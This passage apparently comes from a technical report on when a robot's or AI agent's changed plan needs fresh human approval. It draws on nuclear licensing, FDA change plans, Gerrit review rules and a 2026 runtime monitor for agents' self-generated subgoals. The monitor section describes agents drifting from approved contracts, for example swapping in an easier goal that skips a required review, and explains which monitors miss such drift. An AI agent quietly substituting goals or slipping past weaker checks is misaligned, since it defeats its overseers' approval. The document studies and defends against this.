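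### How a nuclear plant decides whether to ask

A US nuclear plant runs under a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The license is based on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyzes the accidents it must withstand. Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, published online as eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, specifies which changes the plant's operator may make without first getting a license amendment.

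The operator usually starts by screening the modification. Under the regulation, a modification counts as a change only if it affects "a design function, method of performing or controlling the function", or an evaluation showing that the plant will work as intended. Under the agency's manual for inspectors, NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a change needs a full evaluation if it adversely affects any of these, even if the effect is small or the change also has good effects. It also needs one if the operator can't rule out adverse effects. An equivalent replacement, which leaves the design functions unchanged, may need only screening.

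Screening changes by keyword search would miss some of these effects. In an NRC example, a safety report never mentions a pump's bearings but does describe the pump's function. The operator therefore still has to check whether new bearings would affect that function. Similarly, new gripper pads would not show up in the kitchen robot's plan but could affect its hold on the jug.

The evaluation uses eight criteria, and meeting any one of them means that the operator must get an amendment before making the change. They cover:

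- more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already in the report, in the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction, or in the consequences of either (four criteria)
- the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result (two criteria)
- going beyond, or altering, a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- departing from the report's methods of calculation

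An operator also needs an amendment for any change to the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the license itself.

"Minimal" is a vague word, and much of the evaluation relies on engineers' judgement. For radiation doses, however, NRC (1999) supplied numbers when it issued the current version of the rule. Let *D* be the dose that the operator currently calculates for an accident, *L* the legal limit, and *G* a lower guideline that NRC reviewers use for some accidents. An increase Δ*D* is minimal if

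$$\Delta D \le \min\big(0.1\,(L-D),\; G-D\big)$$

In the agency's examples of a fuel-handling accident, the limit is 300 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the thyroid and the guideline is 75. One plant's change raises the dose from 50 to 70 rem, and the operator can go ahead because the formula allows an increase of 25. Another plant's change raises the dose from 25 to 65 rem. The resulting dose is lower than the first plant's, but the operator needs an amendment because the formula allows an increase of only 27.5. The allowance shrinks as a plant's dose approaches the limit. Where the control room limit is 5 rem and the calculated dose is 4, an increase of more than 0.1 rem needs review. The NRC also disregards differences of about 0.1 rem because the calculations are no more accurate than that. Similarly, a robot's tolerances can't usefully be smaller than its sensors' errors.

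If the report conservatively assumed a higher value for some quantity than the plant actually has, the operator may raise the quantity to that value without the NRC counting the change as an increase. An approver can allow similar freedom by approving a bound instead of an estimate. For example, a staff member who approves any empty plastic jug up to 0.4 kg has already approved one that weighs 0.35 kg.

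Each criterion applies separately. According to the NRC, an operator can't offset an increase in the likelihood of an accident with a reduction in its consequences, or use a change that improves safety to avoid review of an unrelated one that reduces it. Under the same rule, a robot couldn't avoid seeking fresh approval to carry hot tea by driving more slowly.

The agency now proposes to relax part of this. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let an operator use overall risk figures, such as the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunction is minimal. The agency declined to allow this in 1999. The danger, according to the inspection manual, is that a change could make an accident rarer but a piece of equipment less reliable, leaving the overall figure the same. The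 NRC argues that risk models have since matured and that a very small increase in total risk shouldn't need its review. Operators would still have to preserve safety margins and layers of protection.

Comments on the 50.59 proposal closed on August 31 (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The proposal was presumably still pending in late October, because *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) then described a different rule as the first major reactor change to become final under the same executive order.

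Robot designers face a similar choice if their software gives each plan a single risk score. A single score is easy to compare with a threshold, but a new route that avoids a wet floor and two chairs could score better than the approved one while passing much closer to a resident. Separate limits for each risk would catch this, but the robot would have to ask for approval more often.

### Changes approved in advance

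Software in a medical device may improve after the device goes on sale, especially if it uses AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily expects a new application for a significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe certain changes in its first application and have the FDA authorize them along with the device, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

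A predetermined change control plan has three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers. The guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*.

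A robot's transition envelope serves much the same purpose, but the FDA's version requires more than a list of changes. The kitchen record lets the robot take a cloth from the drawer if there is none on the hook. An entry in the FDA's style would also include how the robot should confirm that the cloth is soft and clean, and what a wrong choice could do to the table. This takes more work, but people do it before the job starts, when there is still time to think.

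The European Union's test for machinery also depends on what the manufacturer planned for. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) covers autonomous mobile machines among others, and most of it applies from 20 January 2027, according to Baker McKenzie. A "substantial modification" means that the machine needs a new CE mark, which declares that it meets EU requirements. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* summarizes the definition as three conditions, all of which must hold:

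- Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone into use, in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan.
- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The risk is large enough to require new guards or safety devices that involve altering the existing safety circuit, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A robot that only takes another route has not been modified in this sense, though new grasping software might count as a modification. The last condition is still useful for judging plans because it concerns whether the existing protections are enough. If a new plan is safe only with a lid on the jug or with everyone out of the room, it relies on a safeguard that the approved plan did not have. The robot then has a good reason to ask for approval again, even if the goal is the same.

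### Gerrit's rule for carrying votes over

Programmers use Gerrit to review each other's changes before adding them to shared code. An author uploads a change, and reviewers read it and vote. Authors often revise a change after someone has approved it, so Gerrit has a rule about which votes still count. Gerrit applies the rule automatically every time an author uploads a new version.

Gerrit's *Review Labels* describes two common kinds of vote on a code change. The Code-Review vote runs from −2 to +2 and records a person's opinion of the change. By default, the latest version needs at least one +2 and no −2 before the change can enter the shared code. The Verified vote records whether the code compiles and passes its tests, and usually comes from an automated testing system.

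For each kind of vote, a project sets a condition for copying it to a new version. Gerrit classifies the difference between the new version and the previous one, and copies the vote if the difference meets the condition. Otherwise, the vote becomes "outdated", and Gerrit notifies the reviewer to look again. These are the results under the default conditions:

| Difference from the previous version | Code-Review | Verified |
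|---|---|---|
| Only the version's identifier | Carries over | Carries over |
| Only the written description of the change | Outdated | Carries over |
| Only the surrounding code, with no conflict (a trivial rebase) | Carries over | Outdated |
| The surrounding code and the description | Outdated | Outdated |
| The proposed change itself (a rework) | Outdated | Outdated |

The two votes lapse at different times because they depend on different things. A reviewer reads the change and its description, and a trivial rebase alters neither. But the tests ran the change together with the surrounding code, so a rebase makes the old result unreliable. A new description doesn't affect that result. Approval of a robot's plan could work the same way. If somebody moves a chair, the staff member's agreement to the job can stand, but the software should repeat its check for collisions.

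A refusal lasts longer than an approval. A −2 blocks every later version of the change until the reviewer withdraws it, while a +2 has to qualify again for each new version. Robots need the same distinction. If a staff member has refused to let the robot move a walking frame, the planner shouldn't be able to get around the refusal by writing a new plan that gives the frame a different name.

Projects can choose looser conditions than the defaults. One of them, "unchanged-files", copies a vote whenever the new version touches the same files as the previous one, even if the contents of those files are entirely different. A robot rule that checked only the names of the subgoals would have the same flaw.

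### Why a conflict-free rebase can break working code

Suppose a programmer writes a change on Monday, and colleagues add other changes to the shared code on Tuesday. Rebasing Monday's change means reapplying it to Tuesday's code. If both sets of changes alter the same lines, they conflict, and a person has to resolve the conflict. Otherwise, the software can complete the rebase automatically.

Kempin's *Support copying of approvals on trivial rebase* provides the rule for these cases. The program first checks that the description is the same and that each version builds on a single earlier version of the code. It then reapplies the old change to the code beneath the new version and compares the result with the uploaded version. Only an exact match counts as a trivial rebase. If the program can't complete the comparison, it treats the new version as a real change, so the old approval doesn't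 carry over on this ground.

This test shows that the author has not added anything new. It can't show that the code still works, because the software compares only the text of the lines, not what they do. For example, an approved change might use a function that returns a distance in metres, and a colleague might then edit that function, in a different file, to return centimetres. The two changes have no lines in common, so they don't conflict and the reviewer's vote carries over, even though the approved line is now wrong by a factor of 100.

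Kempin acknowledged the problem when introducing the rule. For instance, an author might swap the order of two changes, so that the code uses a method before declaring it. Kempin added, "We can't catch everything in every change using automated tools." Gerrit discards the old test result by default, which provides some protection, but only if the new tests cover whatever has broken.

A robot's plan depends on the room much as a piece of code depends on the code around it. If the room changes, an unchanged plan can still go wrong, as with the hot water poured into the plastic jug. The approval record therefore lists assumptions as well as the plan.

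### Small changes that add up

A rule also has to specify which earlier version to compare a change with. Suppose the kitchen robot's approved route passes 1.6 m from a seated resident, and the robot replans four times on the way, each time moving the route 0.3 m closer to the resident. The approval record allows 0.5 m to either side.

| Replan | Shift from previous route | Shift from approved route | Distance from resident |
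|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 1.3 m |
| 2 | 0.3 m | 0.6 m | 1.0 m |
| 3 | 0.3 m | 0.9 m | 0.7 m |
| 4 | 0.3 m | 1.2 m | 0.4 m |

If the monitor compares each route with the previous one, every shift is within the tolerance and the robot ends up 0.4 m from the resident. If it compares each route with the approved one, it stops the robot at the second replan. The effect ceiling would stop the robot at the third, since it must stay at least 1.0 m from residents, but a ceiling helps only with quantities for which someone has set a limit.

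In general, if each plan may differ from the last by up to a tolerance τ, then after *n* changes the robot's plan *Pₙ* may be as far from the approved plan *P*₀ as

$$d(P_0,P_n)\le n\tau$$

Small changes can't add up when each version must exactly match the one before. If version 2 of a proposed change is identical to version 1, and version 3 is identical to version 2, then version 3 is identical to version 1. Gerrit can therefore compare each trivial rebase with only the previous version, and the change will still match what the reviewer read. With a tolerance such as "within 0.5 m", each version can be within 0.5 m of the previous one even though the latest is more than 0.5 m from the first.

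The nuclear rule is an awkward exception, because an operator has to compare each change with the plant as it now exists, including earlier changes, and not as first licensed. Take an accident with a dose of 25 rem, a limit of 300 and no lower guideline. One change may raise the dose to 52.5 rem, a figure that the NRC gives itself. The next may raise it to about 77, and the one after that to almost 100. Each change can use a tenth of what is left, so after *n* changes of the largest permitted size the remaining margin is

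$$L-D_n=0.9^n\,(L-D_0)$$

After seven such changes, the dose would be about 168 rem, nearly seven times the original, with no amendment for the increase. The plant can never exceed the legal limit this way, and for many accidents the lower guideline would stop the increases much sooner. The operator must also keep a written evaluation of every change and report to the agency at least every 24 months, so someone has a chance to notice the trend, whereas a robot can replan seven times before anyone reads a log.

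Still, the NRC has a good reason for using the current plant. The effect of a new change depends on earlier changes, so a calculation based on the original plant would get it wrong. The same is true for a robot, so it needs both comparisons. The monitor should forecast the effects of a change from the room as it is now, with the chair in its new place and the jug at its current level. It should then measure the total deviation from the plan that the approver saw, and keep that plan as the reference point until there is a fresh approval.

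Measuring changes from the latest version can also make a rule too strict. During the 1999 rulemaking, some people worried about an operator who lowers a dose and later wants to raise it again. Suppose the limit is 300 rem and a plant cuts a dose from 50 rem to 20. Going back to 50 would be an increase of 30, more than the 28 that the formula allows, even though the agency had already accepted 50. A robot that moves within its tolerance and then returns to the approved route avoids this problem if its monitor measures changes from the approved plan.

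### Screen, evaluate, escalate

These rules share a three-step procedure, though not all of them have every step. A quick screen removes the changes that plainly don't matter, fixed criteria decide some of the others, and the rest go to the person or agency that gave the approval. Gerrit has no second step, so a change whose vote doesn't carry over goes straight back to the reviewer. Under the FDA's plans, most of the evaluation happens at the time of the first approval.

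For a robot, the procedure could work like this:

1. Screen: the monitor compares the new plan with the approval record, field by field. If every difference is within a tolerance or on the list of agreed alternatives, and the assumptions still hold, the robot continues.
2. Evaluate: the monitor tests any other difference against criteria in the record. These might include whether the change adds a new kind of effect, uses more than a set share of the remaining margin, or needs a safeguard that the approved plan lacked. Each criterion applies separately.
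3. Escalate: if the change fails any criterion, or the monitor can't tell, the robot holds and the approver decides.

The approver has to accept the evaluation criteria along with the rest of the record. Otherwise the second step would create permissions that nobody gave. The kitchen record has no such criteria, so every unlisted change goes directly from the screen to a person. Adding a few criteria would reduce the questions people have to answer, but each one would also add a chance of error.

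In the nuclear procedure, screening determines only whether a change has any adverse effect, and evaluation then considers the size of the effect. This keeps screening simple and lets it err on the side of sending too many changes on to evaluation. A robot's screen has to allow for small variations in movement, but it can be as strict as the nuclear screen about which object the robot is carrying.

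Nuclear operators screen and evaluate their own changes, even though they have a stake in the result. The system relies on written reasons, inspections and penalties, none of which would restrain a robot's planner in the middle of a job. The monitor should therefore do both the screening and the evaluation for a robot. It should also log the changes it lets through without fresh approval, because the approver sees only the changes that need approval and could not tell from those that a screen was too loose.

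The procedure should cover mistakes as well as proposed changes. When a nuclear operator discovers that its plant accidentally differs from its safety report, the NRC requires the operator either to restore the plant or to review the difference like any other change. Similarly, if a monitor finds that the robot has already picked up the wrong jug, the lack of a new plan shouldn't exempt the mistake from review.

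### What carries over to a robot with seconds to decide

The rule that uncertain changes go to a person carries over to robots only if the robot can stop safely while it waits. A nuclear plant that is waiting for a license amendment can usually keep running under its existing license, and a proposed code change can sit in Gerrit over a weekend without harming anyone. In both cases, refusing or delaying the change leaves things as they were. A robot often replans because the approved plan has just stopped working, so it can't carry on with that plan while a person decides, and it may be holding a jug at the time.

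Evaluation by judgement does not carry over to robots. Engineers can spend days deciding whether an increase is "minimal" and writing down why. A robot's language model could produce a written justification in seconds, but it would come from the same software that proposed the change. The robot's criteria need to be tests the monitor can calculate on the spot, with the difficult judgement done beforehand. The FDA's plans and the nuclear rule's worst-case assumptions are better models than the nuclear evaluation as a whole.

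A robot's monitor can match Gerrit's speed more easily than its precision. Gerrit can tell immediately whether two pieces of code are identical, because code is text and that text is what will run. A robot's readable instructions determine much less of what it does, and the same instruction can lead to different movements on different days. Exact comparison still works for the subgoals, their order and the identity of each object, provided the cameras identify the objects correctly. To check the movement itself, the monitor has to compare limits in the record with measured or predicted results, such as the arm's position, the weight in the hand and the distance to the nearest person.

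The fixed reference point, the separate criteria and the lasting refusal all carry over to robots with little change. They require some stored data and a few comparisons, and they take no longer in a kitchen than in a power plant.

Most of these rules are meant to protect safety or keep equipment working, but the people who approve a robot's plan care about other things too. Suppose the kitchen robot's new plan is to move a resident's handbag before wiping the table it sits on. This creates no new hazard and needs no new guard, so a test like the EU's would not require fresh approval. The resident might still object to a robot handling the bag. The record's rule against touching anything not on its list would catch the change, but a designer who borrowed only the safety criteria would miss it.

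## New subgoals and reordered steps

Two of the six kitchen deviations change the list of subgoals. In deviation 5, the planner inserts "move the frame" because a resident's walking frame blocks the sink. In deviation 6, the robot plans to carry the jug to the sink before wiping the table. The number of steps that differ from the approved plan is a poor guide to whether the approver would still agree, although planning researchers have used this count to judge plan changes for twenty years.

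### Counting changed steps

A planner that starts again from scratch can alter far more of a plan than the problem requires. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that a replacement plan should stay close to the old one. They found that adapting the old plan gave closer replacements than starting again, and did so more efficiently. They measured closeness with a plan edit distance, which counts the steps that appear in only one of the two plans. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, write the distance between an old plan π and a new plan π′ as

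$$D(\pi,\pi')=|\pi\setminus\pi'|+|\pi'\setminus\pi|$$

The smaller the distance between the new plan and the original, the more stable the new plan is. Saetti and Scala value stability because people who have already put effort into validating a plan can follow a close replacement more easily, and this reason applies directly to approvals.

They also showed how to find the closest replacement. Their method gives a planner no penalty for reusing a step of the old plan and a penalty of 1 for every step it adds or drops. They tested it on competition problems after changing the starting situation with up to five random actions. In one family of problems, the average distance from the old plan was 8.85 for plans made from scratch and 1.82 for plans made with their method.

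This distance ignores order. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, point out that "A then B" and "B then A" count as identical plans, although the order of actions can drastically change the outcome. They instead find the longest series of steps that both plans contain in the same order, and count the steps left over in each plan. Dividing by the total number of steps in the two plans gives a score between 0 and 1. The two kitchen deviations score as follows:

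| Change to the five-step plan | Distance ignoring order | Distance counting order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "move the frame" | 1 | 1 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| Carry the jug before wiping the table | 0 | 2 | 2/10 = 0.20 |

Once order counts, the harmless-looking swap scores twice as high as moving a resident's walking frame.

A longer plan makes the problem worse. Suppose a robot has approval to set out ten cups clockwise round a table, but goes anticlockwise instead. The distance that ignores order is 0, while the one that counts order is 18 because no two cups keep their relative order. Now suppose the robot goes clockwise as approved, but adds a step in which it moves a resident's tablets to make room for the fourth cup. Both distances are 1, but the resident may miss a dose or somebody else may take the tablets. A limit high enough to permit the anticlockwise round would also permit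 eighteen insertions like this one.

Patrón and Birch also compare the final states that the two plans should produce, by counting the facts that differ. This count would include the walking frame's new position, but only as one or two facts among the hundreds that describe a dining room. If the robot put the frame back, the difference would be zero.

### The minimal-change rule

Chen and Deng (2026), in *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning*, use an edit distance in a planner for people and robots who build a timber-frame wall together. People may install or remove pieces without telling the robots. If the wall looks as the planner expects, the plan stands. Otherwise the planner applies a minimal-change rule, which picks the feasible plan with the smallest distance from the previous one:

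$$P_t=\arg\min_{P}\,d(P,P_{t-1})$$

$$d(P_t,P_{t-1})=\big|\{v_i\in T_t\cap T_{t-1} : \Gamma_i^{t}\neq\Gamma_i^{t-1}\}\big|$$

Here *T* is the set of pieces ready to install, and Γᵢ is the set of robots assigned to piece *vᵢ*. The distance counts the pieces that are ready both before and after the change but whose assigned robots differ. Chen and Deng tested the planning only in simulation. With two robots and random human interventions, their planner, which approximates the rule, kept the average distance at zero, while two planners that recomputed the assignments from scratch averaged 0.13 and 0.08.

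A distance of zero means that no piece was reassigned, but the robots may still have taken on new jobs. If a person's action makes another piece ready, that piece is not in both sets, so assigning a robot to it adds nothing to the distance. This does little harm on the wall because the design lists every piece and what must come before it, so the planner cannot add a job outside the design.

A dining room has no such drawing. The minimal-change rule can help choose between plans the approver has already permitted, but it cannot establish which plans those are.

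### Commitments to other people

People arrange their own work around a robot's plan, so a small change can upset them more than a large one. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) defines replanning as a new planning problem in which the robot has a new starting state, perhaps new goals, and a set of constraints ψ inherited from the old plan.

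ψ determines the kind of replanning. If ψ is empty, the planner starts again. If ψ penalizes differences from the old plan, the planner keeps the new one similar, which reduces the changes that someone has to explain to a supervisor. ψ can also contain commitments, meaning conditions that other people or machines rely on because of the old plan. The planner incurs a penalty for each commitment it breaks. It treats commitments as preferences because the change in the world may have made some of them impossible to keep.

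Talamadupula and colleagues compared the three kinds on 48 simulated warehouse problems, in which packages fell off vehicles and vehicles broke down. A commitment might be to get a certain package to a certain packager. The plans that stayed most similar to the old ones generally broke the most commitments. The few steps that changed could be the ones others relied on, and a step that stayed the same might no longer keep its commitment because the world had changed.

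In *Plan Commitment*, Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023) measure the distance between plans by objects and resources instead of steps. They argue that two new plans with the same number of changed steps can disturb others to different degrees, and that reusing what the old plan had already booked causes less disruption. In the kitchen, such a measure would at least correctly rank moving the frame as a larger deviation than the swap, because only moving the frame involves a new object. But it would still treat a resident's walking frame much like any other new object, such as a spare sponge.

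Commitments also help only if the robot has a complete list of them. In the warehouse, the software could read them from the old plan, but nobody tells a kitchen robot that a resident is counting on finding the frame by the sink.

### Checking what a new subgoal could lead to

A monitor can examine everything that might follow from a change instead of measuring the change itself. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents such a monitor for software agents. These agents may break a task into subgoals, replace a subgoal that fails, or hand one to another program. In Zhu and Wang's system, each of these changes needs authorization before it takes effect.

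The person in charge first approves a root contract for the whole task. Its main parts are:

- *L*, the sequences of effects that the contract permits
- *B*, the states that must never occur
- *Q*, the conditions that must hold when the task is finished
- *R*, the resources the agent may use
- *O*, obligations still to be met, such as a review

Permission for a sequence always includes permission to stop partway through it. *L* therefore contains the beginning of every sequence in it.

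When the agent proposes a subgoal, it must submit a structured description with a set *K* of all the sequences of effects that the subgoal, together with the work remaining around it, could still produce. The agent's explanation in words carries no authority. If *t* is the sequence of effects so far, the monitor requires

$$K_{\text{new}}\subseteq K_{\text{parent}}\cap\{u : tu\in L\}$$

Here *tu* means *t* followed by *u*. In words, the new subgoal may lead only to things that its parent goal could already have led to, and that the contract still permits after what has happened. The monitor also checks that:

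- no partial sequence in *K* reaches a state in *B*
- the subgoal uses no resource beyond those of its parent and the contract
- no obligation disappears without evidence that someone has met it
- completing the subgoal and the remaining work would still satisfy the parent goal
- the proposal uses the current policy and the current facts

Zhu and Wang prove that an agent under this monitor cannot violate the contract by adopting its own subgoals. They show that throughout the job, the effects so far are in *L* and everything the agent may still do is safe. This is true at the start by assumption. When the monitor accepts a subgoal, *K* becomes a subset of what it was, so whatever was true of every sequence in *K* remains true.

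Before the agent carries out an effect *e*, the monitor checks that some sequence in *K* begins with *e*. The history *t* then becomes *te*, and *K* shrinks to the sequences that can follow *e*. Each remaining sequence *u* is safe from the new state because *eu* was safe from the old one. If the policy or a relevant fact changes from outside, the monitor suspends the task and allows no effect until a new check succeeds. So no step can make the statement false while the task is running.

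The proof relies on assumptions much like those behind the effect ceiling. It also requires *K* to include everything the subgoal could produce. For a robot, the *K* for "rinse the jug" would have to include dropping the jug.

The monitor gives one of four verdicts:

- **Allow:** the change meets every condition and takes effect.
- **Deny:** the monitor has found a definite violation, such as a sequence that reaches a forbidden state.
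- **Indeterminate:** the monitor can't decide, for instance because an observation is missing or the problem exceeds its size limits.
- **Reauthorize:** the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the last check, so the monitor must check again using current information.

Only the first lets the agent act on the change. Reauthorization doesn't necessarily involve a person, because the monitor may find that the existing contract still covers the plan. Changing the contract always requires the person who approved it and starts a new execution.

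A replacement subgoal must fit within the permissions its parent has left after the effects so far. The agent can use another method to recover from a failure, but it cannot regain lost permissions or drop an obligation. Because the contract stays fixed, small changes cannot add up to something it doesn't allow.

### The same last action after two histories

Zhu and Wang illustrate the need for history with an agent that diagnoses a failed software release. It may select a version of the code that nobody has reviewed, record a review, and send live traffic to the selected version. The contract forbids live traffic from reaching unreviewed code. These two sequences end with the same action:

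- select the unreviewed version, record the review, send live traffic to it
- select the unreviewed version, send live traffic to it

In the unsafe case, the agent replaces its goal with an easier one, "production responds", and leaves out the review. A checker that receives only the latest action gets "send live traffic" in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The monitor rejects the replacement goal before the agent can act on it.

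The general proof needs only two actions, *a* and *b*. Suppose that each is safe alone but *b* must not follow *a*. A checker with a fixed list and no memory receives the same information about *b* whether or not *a* has happened, so any list must either allow *b* after *a* or block *b* even when it is harmless.

Suppose a cleaning robot is allowed to wipe up a spill on the floor and to wipe the dining table, but may use the same cloth for both only if it wipes the table first. A list of permitted actions would contain "wipe the floor" and "wipe the table" and would allow them in either order.

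The monitor can detect this without storing the whole history. It only needs an entry such as "this cloth has touched the floor" that the software updates reliably. A camera may not be able to supply that fact later, since a cloth that has been on the floor can look clean.

### The 96 test cases

Zhu and Wang tested the monitor on 48 pairs of software tasks. The two cases in each pair had the same contract, starting state and tools. The agent's changes stayed within the contract in the benign case but departed from it in the drifted case, for example by adding a subgoal with wider effects or carrying out steps in the wrong order. Half of the pairs followed the general structure of tasks in public benchmarks.

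The full monitor completed all 48 benign cases and let none of the 48 drifted ones reach a forbidden state. It denied 43 and required reauthorization in the other 5. In 38 drifted cases, it rejected the change before the agent had caused any protected effect. Zhu and Wang ran five other methods on the same cases. These are the results for the drifted ones:

| Method | Blocked in time | Reached a forbidden state |
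|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 4 | 33 |
| List of effects and resources for each goal | 9 | 33 |
| Check of each step's declared purpose | 9 | 33 |
| Check of the final state | 4 | 33 |
| Check of the full history and proposed continuation | 37 | 0 |
| Full monitor | 48 | 0 |

The final-state check detected all 33 forbidden states, but only after the agent had caused them. A robot relying on this check would detect spilled tea only after the spill.

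The history check was a much stronger alternative. It had access to the contract's permitted sequences and everything the agent had done or proposed to do. It missed 11 drifted cases, none of which reached a forbidden state. In five, a subgoal gained resources that the contract did not give it. Another five relied on an outdated check. In the remaining case, the agent combined parallel subgoals without the required evidence about how their steps could interleave. Even a robot's monitor that checked every step and its order perfectly would similarly need the record's entries for objects and assumptions.

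On a laptop-class chip, the monitor took a median of about 84 microseconds to make a decision about a new subgoal and 22 to check an effect. Decisions took longer when a subgoal had more possible sequences, with a median of about 24 milliseconds for 256, the most the program accepts. Parallel work reaches that limit quickly. Two subgoals of five steps each can interleave in 252 ways, but two of six steps can interleave in 924, for which the monitor would return "indeterminate".

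These results show that the program follows its rules in cases its designers wrote. They don't show how often an agent would drift in practice, because the cases were scripted and no language model proposed the subgoals. They also reveal little about unnecessary refusals. All six methods, even the simple list, completed all 48 benign cases, so those cases were too easy to distinguish better monitors from worse ones.

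The system covers a finite set of states and effects described in advance, with one person in charge. It doesn't turn ordinary language into a contract or account for physical consequences outside the model, and its monitor cannot undo a physical action. Zhu and Wang tested no robots, but their conditions are useful for judging inserted steps by hand, especially the requirement that every partial sequence be safe as well as the complete one.

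### Which inserted steps are only a means

Robots routinely add steps, such as looking again, putting the jug down or turning the wrist after a failed grasp. But a new subgoal can also involve someone's belongings or change the room. The subgoal's name doesn't help distinguish these cases, since a planner could label moving the walking frame "clear access to the sink".

A workable test is to imagine the robot stopping at every point during the inserted step. The step is only a means if, at each of those points, it has affected no person or thing that the approved plan would not have affected, and it has stayed within the record's limits. Applied to the kitchen robot, the test gives these results:

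| Inserted step | Result | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the jug from another angle | Means | The robot stays on its route and at least 1.0 m from residents |
| Put the jug down and grasp it again | Means | The jug goes back on the table or into the sink, and is still empty |
| Wipe a missed patch | Means | The robot uses the same cloth on the same table |
| Push a chair aside | New effect | The record doesn't list the chair, and somebody may be about to sit on it |
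| Ask a resident to move | Brings in a person | The resident may find it hard to stand up |
| Move a handbag off the table | Brings in a possession | The owner has not agreed to it |

Changing how the robot carries out a step can have a new effect. For example, setting the jug down on the floor to regrasp it would create a tripping hazard. Repeating a step can also matter, since a second wipe does no damage but a second dose of medicine might.

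The test covers every stopping point because checking only the final state would miss problems that the plan creates and later undoes. Suppose the planner proposes to move the walking frame, rinse the jug and return the frame. The final state is the same as in the approved plan, but until the frame is back, a resident who wants to stand up has nothing to hold, and the robot might fail before returning it.

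### Deviation 5: the walking frame

The approval does not cover moving the frame. The monitor should block the step and suspend the approval, and the robot should pause and ask the staff member. If they agree, their answer amends the approval to add this one move, and the rest can remain in force.

Two entries in the record support this. The effect ceiling limits the robot to the objects, tools and fittings in the record, and the frame is not among them. The record also assumes that the robot can reach the sink without moving anything, which is no longer true. Even without these entries, the robot would need fresh approval to move the frame, because cleaning the jug is not urgent and the frame belongs to a resident who may depend on it to walk. Moving it even a metre could put it out of the resident's reach.

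The ruling would be different if:

- The staff had agreed to the move in advance. An entry might let the robot move a spare frame with the home's tag to a marked bay while no resident is in the room. The robot would have to read the tag, since a spare frame can look exactly like one in use.
- The robot could reach the sink past the frame without touching it, within its route tolerance and the other limits. It would then need no new subgoal.

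It makes no difference that the planner has added only one step, that the frame would move only a short distance, or that the robot would put it back. If a staff member moves the frame instead, the assumption holds again, but the approval remains suspended until someone allows the robot to continue.

### Deviation 6: the jug before the table

Carrying the jug to the sink before wiping the table should not, by itself, require new approval. The robot handles the same things in the same places, and removing the jug first makes the table easier to wipe. If the robot stopped halfway, the empty jug would be in the sink and the table, though still unwiped, would be no worse than it was at the start.

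The kitchen record as written would nevertheless make the robot hold, because it lists the subgoals "in that order". The monitor has to follow the record, so the record should change. It asks for more than the job needs. The robot must fetch the cloth before it wipes the table, and it must carry the jug to the sink before rinsing it and rinse it before putting it in the rack. Nothing else about the order matters here. The subgoal row could read:

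- Cloth: fetch it, then wipe the table.
- Jug: carry it to the sink, then rinse it, then put it in the rack.
- The robot may interleave the two jobs in any way.

These entries permit

$$\frac{5!}{2!\,3!}=10$$

orders, including the original and the one in deviation 6. An approver can read the two short chains more easily than ten complete plans. If the staff also want the cloth kept away from running water, they can forbid the robot to rinse the jug between fetching the cloth and wiping the table. That rules out four of the ten orders but not deviation 6.

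Other facts would make the order of the table and the jug important enough to ask about:

- The table has a spill that is dripping onto the floor. Wiping it first reduces the risk that someone slips, and the robot might otherwise carry the jug through the puddle.
- A colleague plans to lay the table for tea at 14:25. The delay would break a commitment, although the robot would still finish before its approval expires.
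- Someone is using the sink until 14:20. The approved order would have kept the robot away until then.
- The robot would have to lay the cloth on a dirty surface to free a hand for the jug. It would then wipe the table with a dirty cloth.

The robot's cameras might show the spill or the person at the sink, but not the colleague's plans. The approver therefore needs a simple way to mark the order of steps as binding, such as "wipe the table first, and finish by 14:25". If the record included that instruction, the same swap would suspend the approval.

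## Changed objects and substituted tools

In deviations 3 and 4, the kitchen robot keeps to its approved list of subgoals but is about to use a different thing. It would carry a glass jug of hot tea in place of the empty plastic jug, or wipe the table with a scouring pad in place of the soft cloth. A change of object can take three forms:

- **The same object in a new place.** Somebody has pushed the plastic jug to the far end of the table.
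- **Another object of the same kind.** A second empty plastic jug stands beside the first, and the robot reaches for that one.
- **An object of another kind.** The robot picks up a scouring pad because it can't find the cloth.

Approval to wash a jug should normally still hold if the jug has been moved, because the staff member agreed to have that particular jug washed, and it is still the same jug. But whoever moved it may have filled it or may still want it, so the robot should check again that it is empty.

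The robot may also fail to cope with the move. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) gives results for ten learned policies, some of them modified versions of others, on a simulated task with a bowl. All ten succeeded in at least 90% of attempts when the bowl was in its training position. When it was 22.5 to 47.5 cm from there, five failed every attempt at all six new positions. The best policy's success rate ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the position. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy kept grasping at the usual place after the researchers had removed the object. If a colleague had put the tea where the plastic jug used to be, a robot with this habit would close its hand on the tea.

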